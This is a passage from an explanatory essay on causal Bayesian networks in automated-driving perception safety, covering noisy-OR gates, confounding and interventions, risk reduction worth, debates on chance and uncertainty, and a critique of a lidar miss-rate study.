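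One way to avoid this is the noisy-OR, which Srinivas (2013), in *A Generalization of the Noisy-Or Model*, explains as an OR gate with unreliable input wires. An ordinary OR gate produces the effect whenever at least one cause is present. In a noisy-OR, each cause $i$ that is present has a probability $q_i$ of failing to produce the effect, independently of the others. The effect is absent only if every cause that is present fails, so

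$$P(\text{effect}) = 1 - \prod_{i\ \text{present}} q_i$$

An engineer now needs one number for each cause, so ten causes require ten numbers in place of 1,024 rows.

Portinale and Bobbio use a rule of this kind for the controller's power supplies. A supply that delivers too high a voltage damages a processor with probability 2/3, so $q$ is 1/3. If both supplies deliver too high a voltage, the processor survives only if it escapes damage from each of them, and the probability of damage is

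$$1 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{8}{9}$$

The basic formula gives a probability of zero when no listed cause is present, which is rarely true of a real machine. Analysts can add a leak probability to stand for all the causes they left out. In another version of the controller, the failure of both main power supplies brings the system down only 70% of the time, because a spare is available the other 30% of the time. A leak probability of 0.0001 raises the 70% to 70.003%. The leak hardly matters in that case, but it is the only source of failure when all the listed parts are working.

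A noisy-OR works when the causes act separately, but it can be badly wrong when they act together. Suppose the fusion node used a noisy-OR, with a probability of 0.0001 that a miss by a single sensor makes the whole system miss. The probability of a system miss when both sensors miss would then be about 0.0002, while the node's table has 0.95.

Srinivas's generalization can handle this case because it allows unreliable wires in front of any logical function, including an AND gate. Suppose each wire passes on a miss with probability 0.975 and signals a miss when there was none with probability 0.0001. The AND gate then gives a miss with probability 0.95 when both sensors miss the object and about 0.0001 when one does. When neither misses it, the probability is about one in a hundred million, compared with zero in the original table. The gate therefore reproduces the table almost exactly using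 two numbers. This is only slightly fewer than the table needs for two sensors, but the reduction would be substantial with ten.

### Seeing a bright object and making it brighter

The arrows make it possible to calculate what would happen if someone changed the system. An intervention, written do(luminance = high), sets luminance to high from outside the system, whatever the weather. Calculating what usually accompanies high luminance instead means selecting the cases in which it happened to be high.

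Suppose an engineer wants to adjust the brightness of the camera picture before it reaches the detector, and looks at the records to see which brightness works best. In the three-node network of Gansch and colleagues, 82.5% of bright objects appear in sunshine, 15% in rain and 2.5% in snow. The miss rate among bright objects is therefore

$$P(\text{miss} \mid \text{high}) = 0.825 \times 0.04 + 0.15 \times 0.08 + 0.025 \times 0.105 \approx 0.0476$$

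That is 4.76%, which is lower than the overall rate of 5.5%. But brightening the picture does not stop the snow. If the engineer makes every object bright, the weather keeps its original probabilities:

$$P(\text{miss} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{high})) = 0.6 \times 0.04 + 0.3 \times 0.08 + 0.1 \times 0.105 = 0.0585$$

The rate is now 5.85%, which is worse than doing nothing. Bright objects had seemed easier to detect because they usually appear in good weather. Weather is a confounder, a common cause of luminance and perception that creates a misleading association between them.

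On the graph, an intervention removes every arrow that points into the variable being set. In the factorization, it removes that variable's own factor, as Neurohr (2023), in *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions*, shows for a five-node network. In the three-node network, what remains after setting luminance to high is

$$P(\text{weather}) \times P(\text{perception} \mid \text{weather},\ \text{luminance} = \text{high})$$

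The factor that linked luminance to the weather is no longer present. The direction of the arrows matters for the same reason. Observing a miss raises the probability that the object had low luminance from 15% to about 22%. Forcing the detector to report a miss leaves that probability at 15%, because the intervention removes the arrows into perception and does not change the light.

The same calculations for all three levels of luminance give quite different advice:

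| Luminance | Miss rate when observed | Miss rate when imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

In the records, brighter looks better at every step. When somebody sets the luminance, medium is best and high is worst.

Gansch and colleagues compare a design based on the association with one based on the intervention results. The first adds a step that shifts pictures towards high brightness, which raises the overall miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, or about 16 more misses per 10,000 objects. The second shifts pictures towards medium brightness, partly by darkening 40% of the bright ones, and lowers the rate from 5.5% to 5.39%, or about 11 fewer misses per 10,000 objects.

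These differences are small and, given the tables, could not be much larger. Medium luminance gives the lowest miss rate in all three kinds of weather, so even adjusting every picture to medium luminance would lower the overall rate only to 5.1%. The example also assumes that brightening a picture with software affects the detector exactly as a brighter scene would. That seems doubtful for a real camera, since software cannot recover detail that the sensor never recorded.

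If the graph is right, the engineer can calculate the 5.85% from records of weather, luminance and misses, without an experiment. The engineer works out the miss rate for each kind of weather, then averages these rates using the original weather probabilities. If nobody had recorded the weather, the engineer would have calculated 4.76% from the same records, and nothing in them would have shown that this was the wrong number for the design.

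However, the tables are not always enough to answer a counterfactual question, meaning a question about what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose the detector missed a bright object in sunshine, and an investigator asks whether it would have missed the same object at medium luminance. The miss rates in sunshine are 4% at high luminance and 3.5% at medium. Let the noise term $U$ again be a random number between 0 and 1. If a miss occurs at high luminance when $U$ is below 0.04 and at medium when $U$ is below 0.035, the answer is "yes" with probability 87.5%. But if a miss at medium luminance occurs when $U$ is above 0.965, the answer is always "no". Both versions have the same probability tables, so the investigator needs to know more about how the detector works to choose between them.

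### Which triggering condition matters most?

Engineers with a limited budget want to know which triggering condition to deal with first. Fault tree analysts often use the risk reduction worth to decide, which is the overall probability of failure divided by the probability of failure when a given condition is absent. A value of 2 means failure is half as likely without that condition.

Gansch and colleagues calculate this number for their seven-node perception system both by observing that the cause is absent (association) and by removing the cause (intervention). For occlusion, the results are 2.49 by association and 1.97 by intervention.

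The probabilities behind these ratios explain the gap. The system misses about 1.86 objects in 10,000 overall, and about 0.75 in 10,000 among objects that happen to be unobstructed. But unobstructed objects are also less likely to appear in heavy traffic (34%, compared with 40% of all objects) and less likely to be small (15%, compared with 20%). If the engineers could remove occlusion, perhaps by mounting the sensors high enough to see over parked cars, the traffic and the sizes of the objects would stay the same, and the system would miss about 0.94 objects in 10,000.

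This changes the order of priorities. The risk reduction worth of object distance is 2.31 on either calculation, because distance has no causes in the network that could confound it. Occlusion therefore ranks above distance when calculated by association but below it when calculated by intervention. Traffic density ranks first in both cases, at 4.64. The numbers are invented, although Gansch and colleagues believe they closely reflect a possible real application, so the reversal shows only that such mistakes can happen. They propose testing with data from a real system as the next step.

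In a fault tree of the same system, observing and intervening give the same answer, because the method assumes that the events at the bottom of the tree are independent, which rules out confounding. The tree also allows only two states for each event, so for a fair comparison the network's calculation must also treat an object as either largely hidden or not. The risk reduction worth of occlusion is then 1.4 in the fault tree, while in the network it is 1.33 by association and 1.20 by intervention.

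In the fault tree, traffic density and object distance both have an infinite risk reduction worth. The gates allow a miss only when traffic is heavy and the object is far away, so removing either condition appears to remove all the risk. The stochastic nodes in the network leave some chance of a miss even under good conditions. For example, sensor 2 still misses 0.32% of close objects in light traffic. The comparable values in the network are therefore finite, at 3.59 for traffic density and 2.31 for distance.

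A condition can be common among failures simply because it is common overall, so its probability given a failure can be a misleading measure of how much it contributes. In the three-node network, 41% of all misses happen in sunshine, more than in rain or snow, even though the detector works best in sunshine. *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai, 2025) converts a fault tree for object detection into a Bayesian network and reports the probability that each condition was present, given that detection failed. It is 58.72% for occlusion and 45.76% for adverse weather, and the thesis calls these two the most significant contributors, but these figures alone don't show how much either condition raises the chance of failure.

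Engineers who have identified a harmful condition also need to know how it causes harm. In the network of Gansch and colleagues, heavy traffic can cause a missed detection by hiding objects from sensor 1 or by making sensor 2 less reliable. They calculate each effect separately by imposing heavy traffic along one path and light traffic along the other. The path through sensor 2 alone accounts for 82% of the total effect, and the path through occlusion alone for 2%. The remaining 16% or so appears only when heavy traffic affects both sensors at once, because the fusion node seldom misses an object that one sensor has found. The engineers should therefore improve sensor 2's performance in heavy traffic before they spend money on reducing occlusion.

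## Is the randomness in such a node a fact about the world or about the model?

Even after engineers have put every cause they can think of into a network, its tables still contain probabilities between 0 and 1. In the seven-node network of Gansch and colleagues, sensor 2 misses 6.4% of distant objects in heavy traffic, and nothing in the graph distinguishes these objects from the ones it finds. The misses might be genuine chance, or they might be the combined effect of causes left out of the graph. The network's calculations are the same in both cases, but the difference may affect what engineers do next, because a hidden cause is worth looking for, whereas they can only design around genuine chance.

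Some people regard chance as a feature of the world, and others think that all randomness on the scale of cars and buildings reflects only our ignorance. Many engineers avoid the dispute by calling an uncertainty aleatory when the modeller sees no way to reduce it.

### Laplace's demon

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a being, now called Laplace's demon, that knows the complete present state of the universe and can calculate without limit. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the present state allows only one future. The demon could then predict every missed pedestrian, and the 6.4% would reflect only our ignorance.

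The National Academies reviewers thought this was a reasonable way to read earthquake models. The number of magnitude 6 to 7 earthquakes a block of crust will produce in the next fifty years depends largely on the present condition of the rock, which nobody knows in detail. A very long record would show how often such earthquakes occur in a typical fifty-year period, and an analyst could sensibly adopt that frequency as a degree of belief. On this reading, the frequency would still be a measure of ignorance about the next fifty years.

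Philosophers have a stronger argument, which starts from what a number must do to deserve the name "chance". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance*, the most prominent requirement is that known chances should guide belief. A reasonable person who knows the chance of an outcome, and nothing else relevant, should be exactly that confident that it will happen. David Lewis, who made the idea precise in 1980, called it the Principal Principle. It causes trouble for chance in a deterministic world:

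1. Suppose the chance that a coin will land heads on the next toss is one half.
2. Someone who learns this should be 50% confident of heads, and more facts about the past should not change that, because the chance already takes the past into account.
3. In a deterministic world, the complete past and the laws settle how the coin will land, so someone who knew them would be certain of the result.
4. The number one half has therefore failed to do the job of a chance.

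A similar argument is that an outcome with a chance above zero must be able to happen, given everything that has happened so far. If the world is deterministic and the coin is going to land heads, tails cannot happen, so its chance is zero. Schaffer (2007), in *Deterministic Chance?*, also connects chance to time, laws, causation and the intrinsic features of an event, and concludes that chances in a deterministic world can only be 0 or 1.

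Quantum randomness alone is a weak basis for claiming that the 6.4% is chance. Physicists usually treat events such as radioactive decay as truly random, but Emery, in *Chance and Determinism*, discusses Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory with deterministic laws that still yields the standard probabilities for experiments. Gansch and Adee accept that nature is inherently probabilistic on a very fine scale, but they think deterministic relations dominate on the scale engineers work with. Defending the claim that the 6.4% is chance therefore requires explaining how chance could exist at the level of sensors and traffic, even if everything underneath is deterministic.

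### Chance above a deterministic base

Emery thinks the best case for such chance comes from what probabilities explain. Gas released from one half of a box spreads through the whole box. The laws of motion work equally well backwards in time, so they also allow spread-out gas to gather in one half. Nobody sees this happen, and the usual explanation is that it is extremely unlikely. Only a tiny share of the particle arrangements that would look the same to us lead to it.

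We could predict the gas's behavior with a probability that is only a degree of belief, so successful prediction does not prove that the probability is objective. But if a probability explains why the gas spreads, it must be independent of us, because neither our evidence nor our reasoning causes the gas to spread.

Opponents reply that the particles' exact starting positions and speeds, together with the laws, already explain what each gas does. McCoy (2019), in *No Chances in a Deterministic World*, also denies that statistical mechanics, the theory behind the gas example, is a problem for people who reject deterministic chance. Emery answers that scientists routinely give the probabilistic explanation, so it should be the default view. This answer has some merit, because explaining each gas separately makes it look like a coincidence that they all spread.

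List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, respond to Schaffer's argument more directly. They accept nearly all of his requirements and agree that these rule out chance in a deterministic world described in full detail. But they think the requirements apply separately to each level of description, and that a less detailed description of the same world can allow more than one possible future.

Their example is a system whose state is a number $s$ between 0 and 1. At each step, a fixed rule replaces $s$ with

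$$f(s) = \begin{cases} 2s & \text{if } s \le \tfrac{1}{2} \\ 2 - 2s & \text{if } s > \tfrac{1}{2} \end{cases}$$

A deterministic system starts at 1/7 and moves to 2/7, 4/7, 6/7, back to 2/7 and then to 4/7 again. If the description records only whether the number is at most one half (A) or above one half (B), the same history becomes A, A, B, B, A, B.

In this description, the letters so far never determine the next one. If the first letter is A, the system started somewhere between 0 and 1/2. The second letter is A if it started at or below 1/4 and B if it started above, and these two ranges are equally long. Each further letter halves the range again, but both letters always remain possible, so the sequence can behave like a series of fair coin tosses. Dividing the numbers into more ranges, as long as there are finitely many, still leaves the next letter undetermined, because the rule typically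 doubles small differences at every step.

List and Pivato also give a test for probabilities that express only ignorance. A probability is purely epistemic if it would become 0 or 1 once you learned the complete history of the system so far, described at the level you are using. Before a gambler throws two dice, the probability of a pair of ones is chance at the everyday level, because knowing everything about the table and the earlier throws at that level would not change it. Once the dice have landed behind a screen, the probability is purely epistemic, because the history now includes the result.

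Schaffer's well-informed observer would know the exact number $s$, or the exact motion of the dice. List and Pivato regard it as a category mistake to combine a probability from one level with information from another, as this observer does. Glynn's *Deterministic Chance* (2010) had already defended chances in deterministic worlds by appealing to the probabilistic laws of the special sciences (those above fundamental physics).

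The reply works, but it makes chance relative to a description, as List and Pivato acknowledge. They do not claim that any level is objectively the right one, and they allow that people may use the higher level only because the lower one is too complicated for them. A believer in Laplace's demon could accept all this and still say that the demon would not need the concept of chance.

The argument shows that the future is open at the higher level, but it does not fix the probabilities that a safety calculation needs. List and Pivato choose one half for each letter because it fits the symmetry of the system, though they acknowledge that the same set of possible histories permits other values.

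Engineers set a causal Bayesian network's level of description by choosing its variables, but they cannot choose whether those variables fully determine the outcome.

### The label as the modeller's choice

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen offer a practical definition that avoids the question of determinism. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller thinks more data or a refined model could reduce it, and aleatory otherwise. The 6.4% might then be aleatory for a carmaker that has only the supplier's test summary, and epistemic for the supplier, which has the raw recordings from the same sensor.

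This definition is useful because it shows where further work could help. Awkwardly, it also implies that a modeller with little imagination has less epistemic uncertainty than a thoughtful one. Li and colleagues call the paper that proposed this definition seminal, but their own definition places aleatory uncertainty in the structure itself, so the modeller cannot choose which uncertainty counts as aleatory.

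The National Academies reviewers illustrate the modeller's choice with two ways to estimate earthquake hazard at a site in the eastern United States. One model treats earthquakes as random events, equally likely anywhere in a region and at any time. The other represents individual faults, but the analysts are unsure of their number, location, size and stress. Because so little is known about the faults, both models give about the same average hazard and the same total uncertainty. But much more of that uncertainty is epistemic in the fault model, so the curves that show the range of expert doubt, including the median curve, differ greatly between the two.

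The reviewers cite a 1995 study by Veneziano and do not conclude that only the average matters. The study found that the average is enough for a decision if nobody expects it to change during the life of the project. If new research might change it, the decision should allow for that. For example, the owner of a finished plant may have to pay for expensive strengthening if the estimated hazard rises above a legal limit, but gains little if it falls. The decision therefore depends on how much of the total uncertainty later research might resolve. This is close to Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's criterion, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether earthquakes are really random.

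*Interpretation of probability in structural safety* (Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues, 2025) reports that structural engineers still disagree about what failure probabilities mean, after more than fifty years of using them. Some treat the probabilities as frequencies and others as degrees of belief. Engineers also call the probabilities "nominal" to stress that they are conditional on a model and the available observations. The mathematics then serves to keep decisions consistent with both. Vrouwenvelder and colleagues also discuss whether calculated probabilities should match observed failures, and what people mean by the "true" probability of failure.

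Their recommendations follow the thinking of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), which publishes a model code with standard distributions for loads and materials. An annex to the code, *Bayesian Interpretation of Probabilities*, says that a plain frequency interpretation requires a stable world and a great deal of data, and that structural design almost never has either. The committee treats probabilities as degrees of belief, and claims only that carefully assigned probabilities will be correct on average over many decisions. It still allows a limited frequency interpretation, in which the structure has a certain failure rate if the statistical models are right.

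That condition matters because the probability may be correct given the model, while the real danger comes from something the model does not contain. The annex warns that the code's numbers leave out gross errors, and names these as one of the main reasons calculated probabilities differ from observed failure rates.

### Two planets and a third

Gansch and Adee use a universe with only two planets to show how a model can be random when the system isn't. The planets attract each other and move in elliptical orbits. One model uses Newton's laws to predict the planets' positions at any later time from their initial positions and velocities, without any randomness. The other model comes from watching the planets repeatedly and recording how often each is in each region of space. It gives only probabilities, so a planet's exact position at a given moment is subject to aleatory uncertainty.

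Both models are correct. Gansch and Adee suggest that the Newtonian model is suitable for calculating a satellite's path and the probabilistic model for predicting the chance of a meteor impact. They conclude that determinism and probability are properties of the model and not only of the system.

The example shows that a deterministic system can have a correct probabilistic model, but not that the modeller is free to call the uncertainty aleatory. Suppose a planet has a circular orbit, so that at a randomly chosen time it has a one in four chance of being in any given quarter of the orbit. Anyone with a dated record of its past positions could work out the period and predict which quarter it will be in tomorrow. The probability therefore fails List and Pivato's test for chance, and Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen would count the uncertainty as epistemic because the modeller can easily reduce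 it. The sequence of As and Bs is a better case for chance, because no record of past letters determines the next one.

Both models can also have epistemic uncertainty, which in the probabilistic model shrinks as observations accumulate. If the planets are lumpy and the Newtonian model treats them as points, its predictions will be slightly off until somebody measures how their mass is distributed.

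Now suppose the planets start to move in a way that neither model predicted, because of a third planet nobody knew about. Better estimates of the old quantities won't help, since both models leave out the third planet. Before the discovery, the astronomers did not know that their models were missing anything. Gansch and Adee call the possibility of such an omission ontological uncertainty.

Gansch and Adee want a third category because this kind of uncertainty needs different remedies. Suppose a perception model recognises only cars and pedestrians. With more pictures of both, engineers can better estimate how often the system confuses them, but to learn how it reacts to a kangaroo, they need to study the environment more thoroughly before release and monitor the vehicles on the road afterwards. Backup systems can compensate for many known weaknesses, but Gansch and Adee doubt that they help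 much here, because engineers can only design for what they know about. They add that engineers can never rule out this kind of uncertainty for a vehicle on open roads, so the vehicle's safety case should address it.

One objection is that the astronomers did not know about the third planet, so their uncertainty was epistemic. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen count uncertainty as epistemic if refining the model could reduce it, and adding a planet refines the model. Li and colleagues also class imperfect modelling as epistemic. Gansch and Adee concede that the boundary between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred. As a rule of thumb, they associate epistemic uncertainty with a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty with its correctness, and suggest that surprise is a sign of ontological uncertainty.

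The boundary can be blurred, as an example from astronomy shows. Uranus did not quite follow its predicted path because the model left out a planet, and in 1846 astronomers used the discrepancy to find that planet, Neptune.

The objection is right about the classification, since nothing about the third planet makes it unknowable, but there is a practical reason to keep the separate name. Engineers who are unsure of a probability in a table can calculate how much it affects the result, but they can't do this for a variable they have never thought of. Gansch and Adee's example includes an "unknown" state for the object in front of the car and gives it a probability of 0.1. Including this state is a sensible reminder, much like Kaplan and Garrick's category for scenarios nobody has thought of, but the 0.1 is an assumption that can't be checked within the model.

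### Leaving out the weather

Observers could detect the third planet because the other two moved in ways that the Newtonian model did not allow. A missing cause is harder to notice in a network of stochastic nodes, because the network already allows outcomes to vary.

The three-node network of Gansch and colleagues, which models weather, luminance and perception, shows how this can happen. Suppose the engineers never recorded the weather, so their network has only luminance and perception, and they find that the detector misses 4.76% of bright objects. More data from the same roads would make this figure more precise but would not help them predict which objects the detector will miss, so they might well call the remaining uncertainty irreducible.

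If they then record the weather, the single rate splits into three. The detector misses 4% of bright objects in sunshine, 8% in rain and 10.5% in snow, so part of the noise came from the weather, which they had left out.

How large a part? Let $Y$ be 1 if the detector misses a bright object and 0 if it finds it, and let $W$ be the weather. The law of total variance divides the variance of $Y$ into the average variance within each kind of weather and the variance between the three miss rates:

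$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid W)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid W])$$

With the numbers from the network, this is

$$0.04536 \approx 0.04507 + 0.00029$$

The weather therefore accounts for only about 0.6% of the variance. If one forecaster used the weather to estimate the probability that the detector will miss the next bright object, and another always answered 4.76%, the first forecaster's average squared error would be only about 0.6% smaller.

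Knowing the weather barely helps predict whether the detector will miss a particular object, but the other 99.4% need not be chance. It could come from things like clothing, posture or the background. A trained neural network usually gives the same answer for identical images, so someone who knew every pixel could predict most of what looks random in the three-node network. The arrival of light at the camera might still be random, if quantum events are truly random. Gansch and colleagues invented the numbers, so the 0.6% only illustrates the method.

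The share of the variance due to weather depends on how many objects the question covers. Suppose the cars in a fleet meet 1,000 bright objects on one day, all in the same weather, and the misses are otherwise independent. The expected number of misses is 40 if the day is sunny, 80 if it is rainy and 105 if it snows. The weather now accounts for about 86% of the variance in the number of misses, because it affects all 1,000 objects together, while the variation between objects largely averages out. Knowing the weather would therefore remove most of the uncertainty about the fleet's total, even though it would remove very little for one pedestrian.

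Leaving the weather out of the model also makes misses on the same day correlated, much as the unknown failure rate made failures of the two identical sensors correlated. One miss raises the probability of missing the next bright object that day from 4.76% to about 5.37%.

The interpretation of the original 4.76% depends on the view of chance. A believer in Laplace's demon would say that it reflects ignorance, as do the three rates that replaced it. List and Pivato could treat all four figures as chances, the first relative to a description without weather and the other three relative to one that includes it. Under Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition, the original uncertainty was epistemic if the engineers could foresee that more information would reduce it. They arguably should have thought of the weather, since any car with a rain sensor could record it.

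Stochastic nodes therefore represent aleatory uncertainty only in a limited sense. Gansch and Adee define this uncertainty as "irreducible for a given choice of a probabilistic model", and the 4.76% fits that definition for a model without weather. But the number in the table does not show whether the outcome depends on chance, on an unrecorded cause, or on both. A probability between 0 and 1 also does not show that engineers should stop looking for causes.

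When a causal network omits a variable, the variable's connections matter more than the size of its effect. Weather explains only 0.6% of the variance among bright objects, but leaving it out reverses the advice on whether to brighten the picture, because weather affects luminance as well as perception. If the engineers had left out something that affects only perception, such as the colour of a pedestrian's coat, the prediction for brightening would still be right.

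## What did networks learned from lidar data show?

Gansch and colleagues invented the miss rates in their networks, so their results show how the calculation works but not how well any real detector performs. Adee and colleagues, a partly overlapping group from Bosch and the University of Kaiserslautern, had already tried to learn such rates from recordings in a study they presented at a 2021 conference. They mounted four lidars on the roof corners of a car, drove mostly on highways near Stuttgart, and trained a neural network to detect other vehicles in the lidar data. They collected about 20,000 instances, each an object labeled with its position and circumstances. According to Adee's doctoral thesis, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (2023), the detector looked only for cars, so the results don't cover pedestrians.

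Two lidar experts helped to draw the graph, which has seven nodes. Weather influences whether the road is wet and how much light there is, and the road and the light influence whether there are reflections. Reflections, occlusion and truncation then influence whether the detector misses a car. (Truncation means that part of the car lies outside the sensors' field of view.)

Adee and colleagues had to infer which cars the detector had missed in the recordings. They compared the position of each detection with the labelled positions of the real cars, and counted a labelled car without a matching detection as a false negative. The count therefore depends on whether the labels are correct and how close a detection must be to a labelled position to match.

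They also divided the area around the recording car into cells 20 metres long and 10 metres wide, and learned a separate network for each cell, using the same graph for all of them. This lets the miss rate vary with position. Dense fog, for example, affects distant cars more than near ones. Position also matters because missing a nearby car is generally more dangerous than missing a distant one.

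Each entry in a conditional probability table is a relative frequency:

$$P(\text{miss} \mid u) = \frac{\text{number of missed cars in circumstances } u}{\text{number of all cars in circumstances } u}$$

Here $u$ is one combination of the parents' states, such as a largely occluded car with no truncation and no reflections. The entry is 0.25 whether the detector missed 3 of 12 such cars in a cell or 3,000 of 12,000.

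### Occlusion, distance and a missing baseline

The detector worked better close to the recording car than far away. The miss rates were roughly symmetrical around the car, with slightly more misses in front and on the right. Largely occluded cars had a higher miss rate than fully visible ones. These patterns are unsurprising, which suggests that the tables reflect real effects.

The results for rain show how much such a table depends on the recordings. Adee found only a slightly higher miss rate in rain than in sunshine, although other research has found that rain impairs lidar. He suggests this is because the recordings contain mainly light rain. An engineer who used the table's "rainy" row for a downpour would probably underestimate the miss rate.

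To find out what causes the misses, Adee and colleagues set the miss node to "yes" and calculated the resulting probability of each circumstance. They call this causal inference, but it only conditions on a miss and doesn't intervene on any circumstance. For daylight, for instance, it gives the probability that it was day when the detector missed a car, which will be high if the team drove mostly by day.

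Adee and colleagues then checked how well the network predicted misses from the other labels, apparently using one circumstance at a time. The accuracy was 71.6% for occlusion, 75.4% for weather, 76.1% for road condition and 76.3% for reflections. They consider this substantial but give no baseline. If the detector missed a quarter of all cars, always answering "detected" would be right 75% of the time. The paper reports neither the overall miss rate nor the rule for scoring a predicted probability as right or wrong. It is also odd that occlusion had the lowest accuracy, since the maps show that it has a clear effect.

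It is also unclear which data they used for the check. The evaluation section refers to the test dataset, while the conclusion gives the result as roughly 75% "on the training data". Accuracy on the training data would be weaker evidence, because the tables came from those same cars. Adee and colleagues point out that even separate test data can make a model look more accurate than it is, because they often come from the same places and drives as the training data.

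### About nine cars for each combination

The study's 20,000 instances were divided among 140 cells, an average of only about 143 per cell. The cells formed a 14 × 10 grid covering 140 metres in front of and behind the car and 50 metres on either side, an area of 280 by 100 metres.

The miss node divides each cell's instances again. Truncation and reflection have two states each, and occlusion has four (fully visible, partly occluded, largely occluded and unknown), so the table has 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 combinations of parents' states. Each combination has about nine cars on average, but the cars are spread unevenly, and several maps in the thesis have empty cells because no car there fitted the description.

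Nine cars are too few to estimate a miss rate precisely. If the true rate is 10%, there is a 39% chance that the detector finds all nine and the table entry is zero. Finding all nine is consistent with a true rate as high as 28%, at 95% confidence, yet the network would assign zero probability to a miss in those circumstances.

In the map for fully visible cars, the miss rate drops abruptly to zero in some cells. Adee and colleagues don't explain these zeros and say that the cells need more data and analysis. Chance could account for some of them. This map combines the rows for truncation and reflection, so a cell would have about 36 fully visible cars if the four occlusion states were equally common. With a true miss rate of 5%, about 16% of such cells would show no misses.

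The number of instances is uncertain. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2021) describes a follow-up with the same kinds of sensors and again reports around twenty thousand instances. But it also reports 199,645 data points from highways and 863 from urban roads, about ten times as many in total, and does not reconcile the figures. The larger number would give each combination about 90 data points on average, but these would add less information than their number suggests if many of them show the same car a moment later.

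In the original study, Adee and colleagues planned to add confidence intervals for the tables. An interval would show the difference between three misses in 12 cars and 3,000 in 12,000. In the thesis, Adee instead uses a form of pointwise mutual information, a measure of how strongly two events go together, and treats a low value as a sign of high epistemic uncertainty. His formula for events $x$ and $y$ simplifies to

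$$\frac{P(x, y)^2}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

This measure is a poor substitute for an interval because it uses only proportions, so it gives the same value for 12 cars as for 12,000. It also gives higher values to common events. Adee interprets 0 as independence and 1 as complete dependence, but for independent events the formula gives $P(x)\,P(y)$, which isn't zero. Suppose the detector misses 20% of cars and, independently, 10% of cars appear with reflections. The measure is then 0.02 for a miss with reflections and 0.18 for a miss without them.

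Adee found a similar pattern in the recordings, where misses seemed to depend more on the absence of reflections than on their presence. He concluded that the measure did not support the slightly higher miss rate he had found with reflections. Reflections were rare, which might alone explain the pattern.

### Looking for a missing cause

Better estimates of the table entries would not help if the experts had left an important cause out of the graph. In the follow-up study, Adee and colleagues tried to find such causes. They looked for scenes whose outcomes were improbable according to the network, and asked experts what might explain those outcomes.

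The method is easier to follow with the earlier example of engineers who forgot to record the weather. Their network contains only luminance and perception, and its miss rates are 8.20% at low luminance, 5.27% at medium and 4.76% at high. The method then works as follows:

1. The researchers randomly select 80% of the data to learn the tables and keep 20% for the test. They learn one network for the whole area this time, without dividing it into cells.
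2. For each test object, they look up the probability of what actually happened. For a missed bright object this is 0.0476, the lowest probability in the example.
3. They calculate a p-value, the share of training objects whose outcomes were at least as improbable. Many objects have exactly the same probability, so they use a range that runs from the share with a lower probability to the share with a lower or equal one. Missed bright objects make up 1.9% of all objects, and no outcome is less probable, so their range is 0 to 0.019.
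4. They compare the range with a significance level of 0.05. An object scores 1 if its whole range is below that level, 0 if the whole range is above it, and a fraction if the range straddles it. A missed bright object scores 1. A missed object at low luminance has a range of about 0.043 to 0.055 and scores 0.59.
5. They add up the scores in each scene, and flag the scene if the total exceeds 5% of the number of objects in it. A scene with 100 bright objects therefore needs at least six misses.
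6. Experts examine the flagged scenes. For each one they either propose a missing cause or accept the scene as a random occurrence.
7. The researchers add a proposed cause to the graph, learn the tables again and count the flagged scenes. A lower count is evidence for the new cause, but the experts make the final decision.

Adding up the scores by scene helps because objects in the same scene share conditions. In rain, the detector in the example would miss about eight of 100 bright objects, so rainy scenes would often exceed the limit. An expert looking at the flagged scenes might then notice the rain.

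Adee and colleagues flagged an average of 3.68% of their test scenes, few enough for experts to examine individually. In the test for missed cars, they used the random split that produced the most flagged scenes. The experts proposed causes for 33 of these scenes and attributed the other 29 to chance.

The experts mentioned traffic density and vehicle dimensions most often, 20 times each. They also noticed cars loaded on a trailer, which nobody had labelled in the recordings. An algorithm that only searches for arrows between recorded variables could not have suggested this factor. The experts mentioned labelling errors eight times, and in those cases the labels may have been wrong about the supposed miss.

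A proposed cause can be tested only if somebody has labelled it. Adee and colleagues chose traffic density, vehicle activity (whether a car is parked, stopped or moving) and context (highway or urban road). They did not test vehicle dimensions, although the experts had named it as often as traffic density. They also tried removing truncation, to see whether it belonged in the graph. These were the results:

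| Change to the graph | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density influences misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density influences occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density influences reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Vehicle activity influences misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Context influences misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Truncation no longer influences misses | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

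The experts wanted more data before deciding about context, because only 0.4% of the data points came from urban roads. They accepted traffic density as a cause of both occlusion and misses, which makes it a confounder in the new graph.

This is reasonable evidence that traffic density helps to predict misses, but weaker evidence that it causes them. Adee and colleagues tested traffic density on the same recordings that had led them to consider it. A lower count of flagged scenes shows only that the new variable improves the fit to the data, which could also happen if traffic density merely accompanies the real cause. They acknowledge that a third, missing variable might explain the apparent effect.

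The 29% increase is also weaker grounds for rejecting vehicle activity than it seems. In the thesis, Adee treats traffic density as a property of a whole scene and vehicle activity as a property of an individual car. If most scenes mix parked and moving cars, an effect of vehicle activity will not concentrate misses in particular scenes, and the test will tend not to detect it. Adding vehicle activity also divides the same data among more table rows. If, by chance, the detector missed almost no cars in one of the smaller rows, any later miss there would look extremely improbable, which could raise the number of flagged scenes even if vehicle activity does matter.

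### Bad luck or an unknown cause?

The procedure is supposed to separate randomness, which the network should represent as a probability, from lack of knowledge, which calls for a new node. Adee and colleagues use the 5% significance level to do this, which they say they chose only because earlier work on such tests had used it.

In a significance test, a researcher normally rejects a hypothesis if the result is more improbable than a set limit. Adee and colleagues instead keep the network and treat an improbable scene as a sign that the network is missing a cause. They concede that this assumes some triggering condition lies behind every flagged scene, when a scene may exceed the limit through randomness alone.

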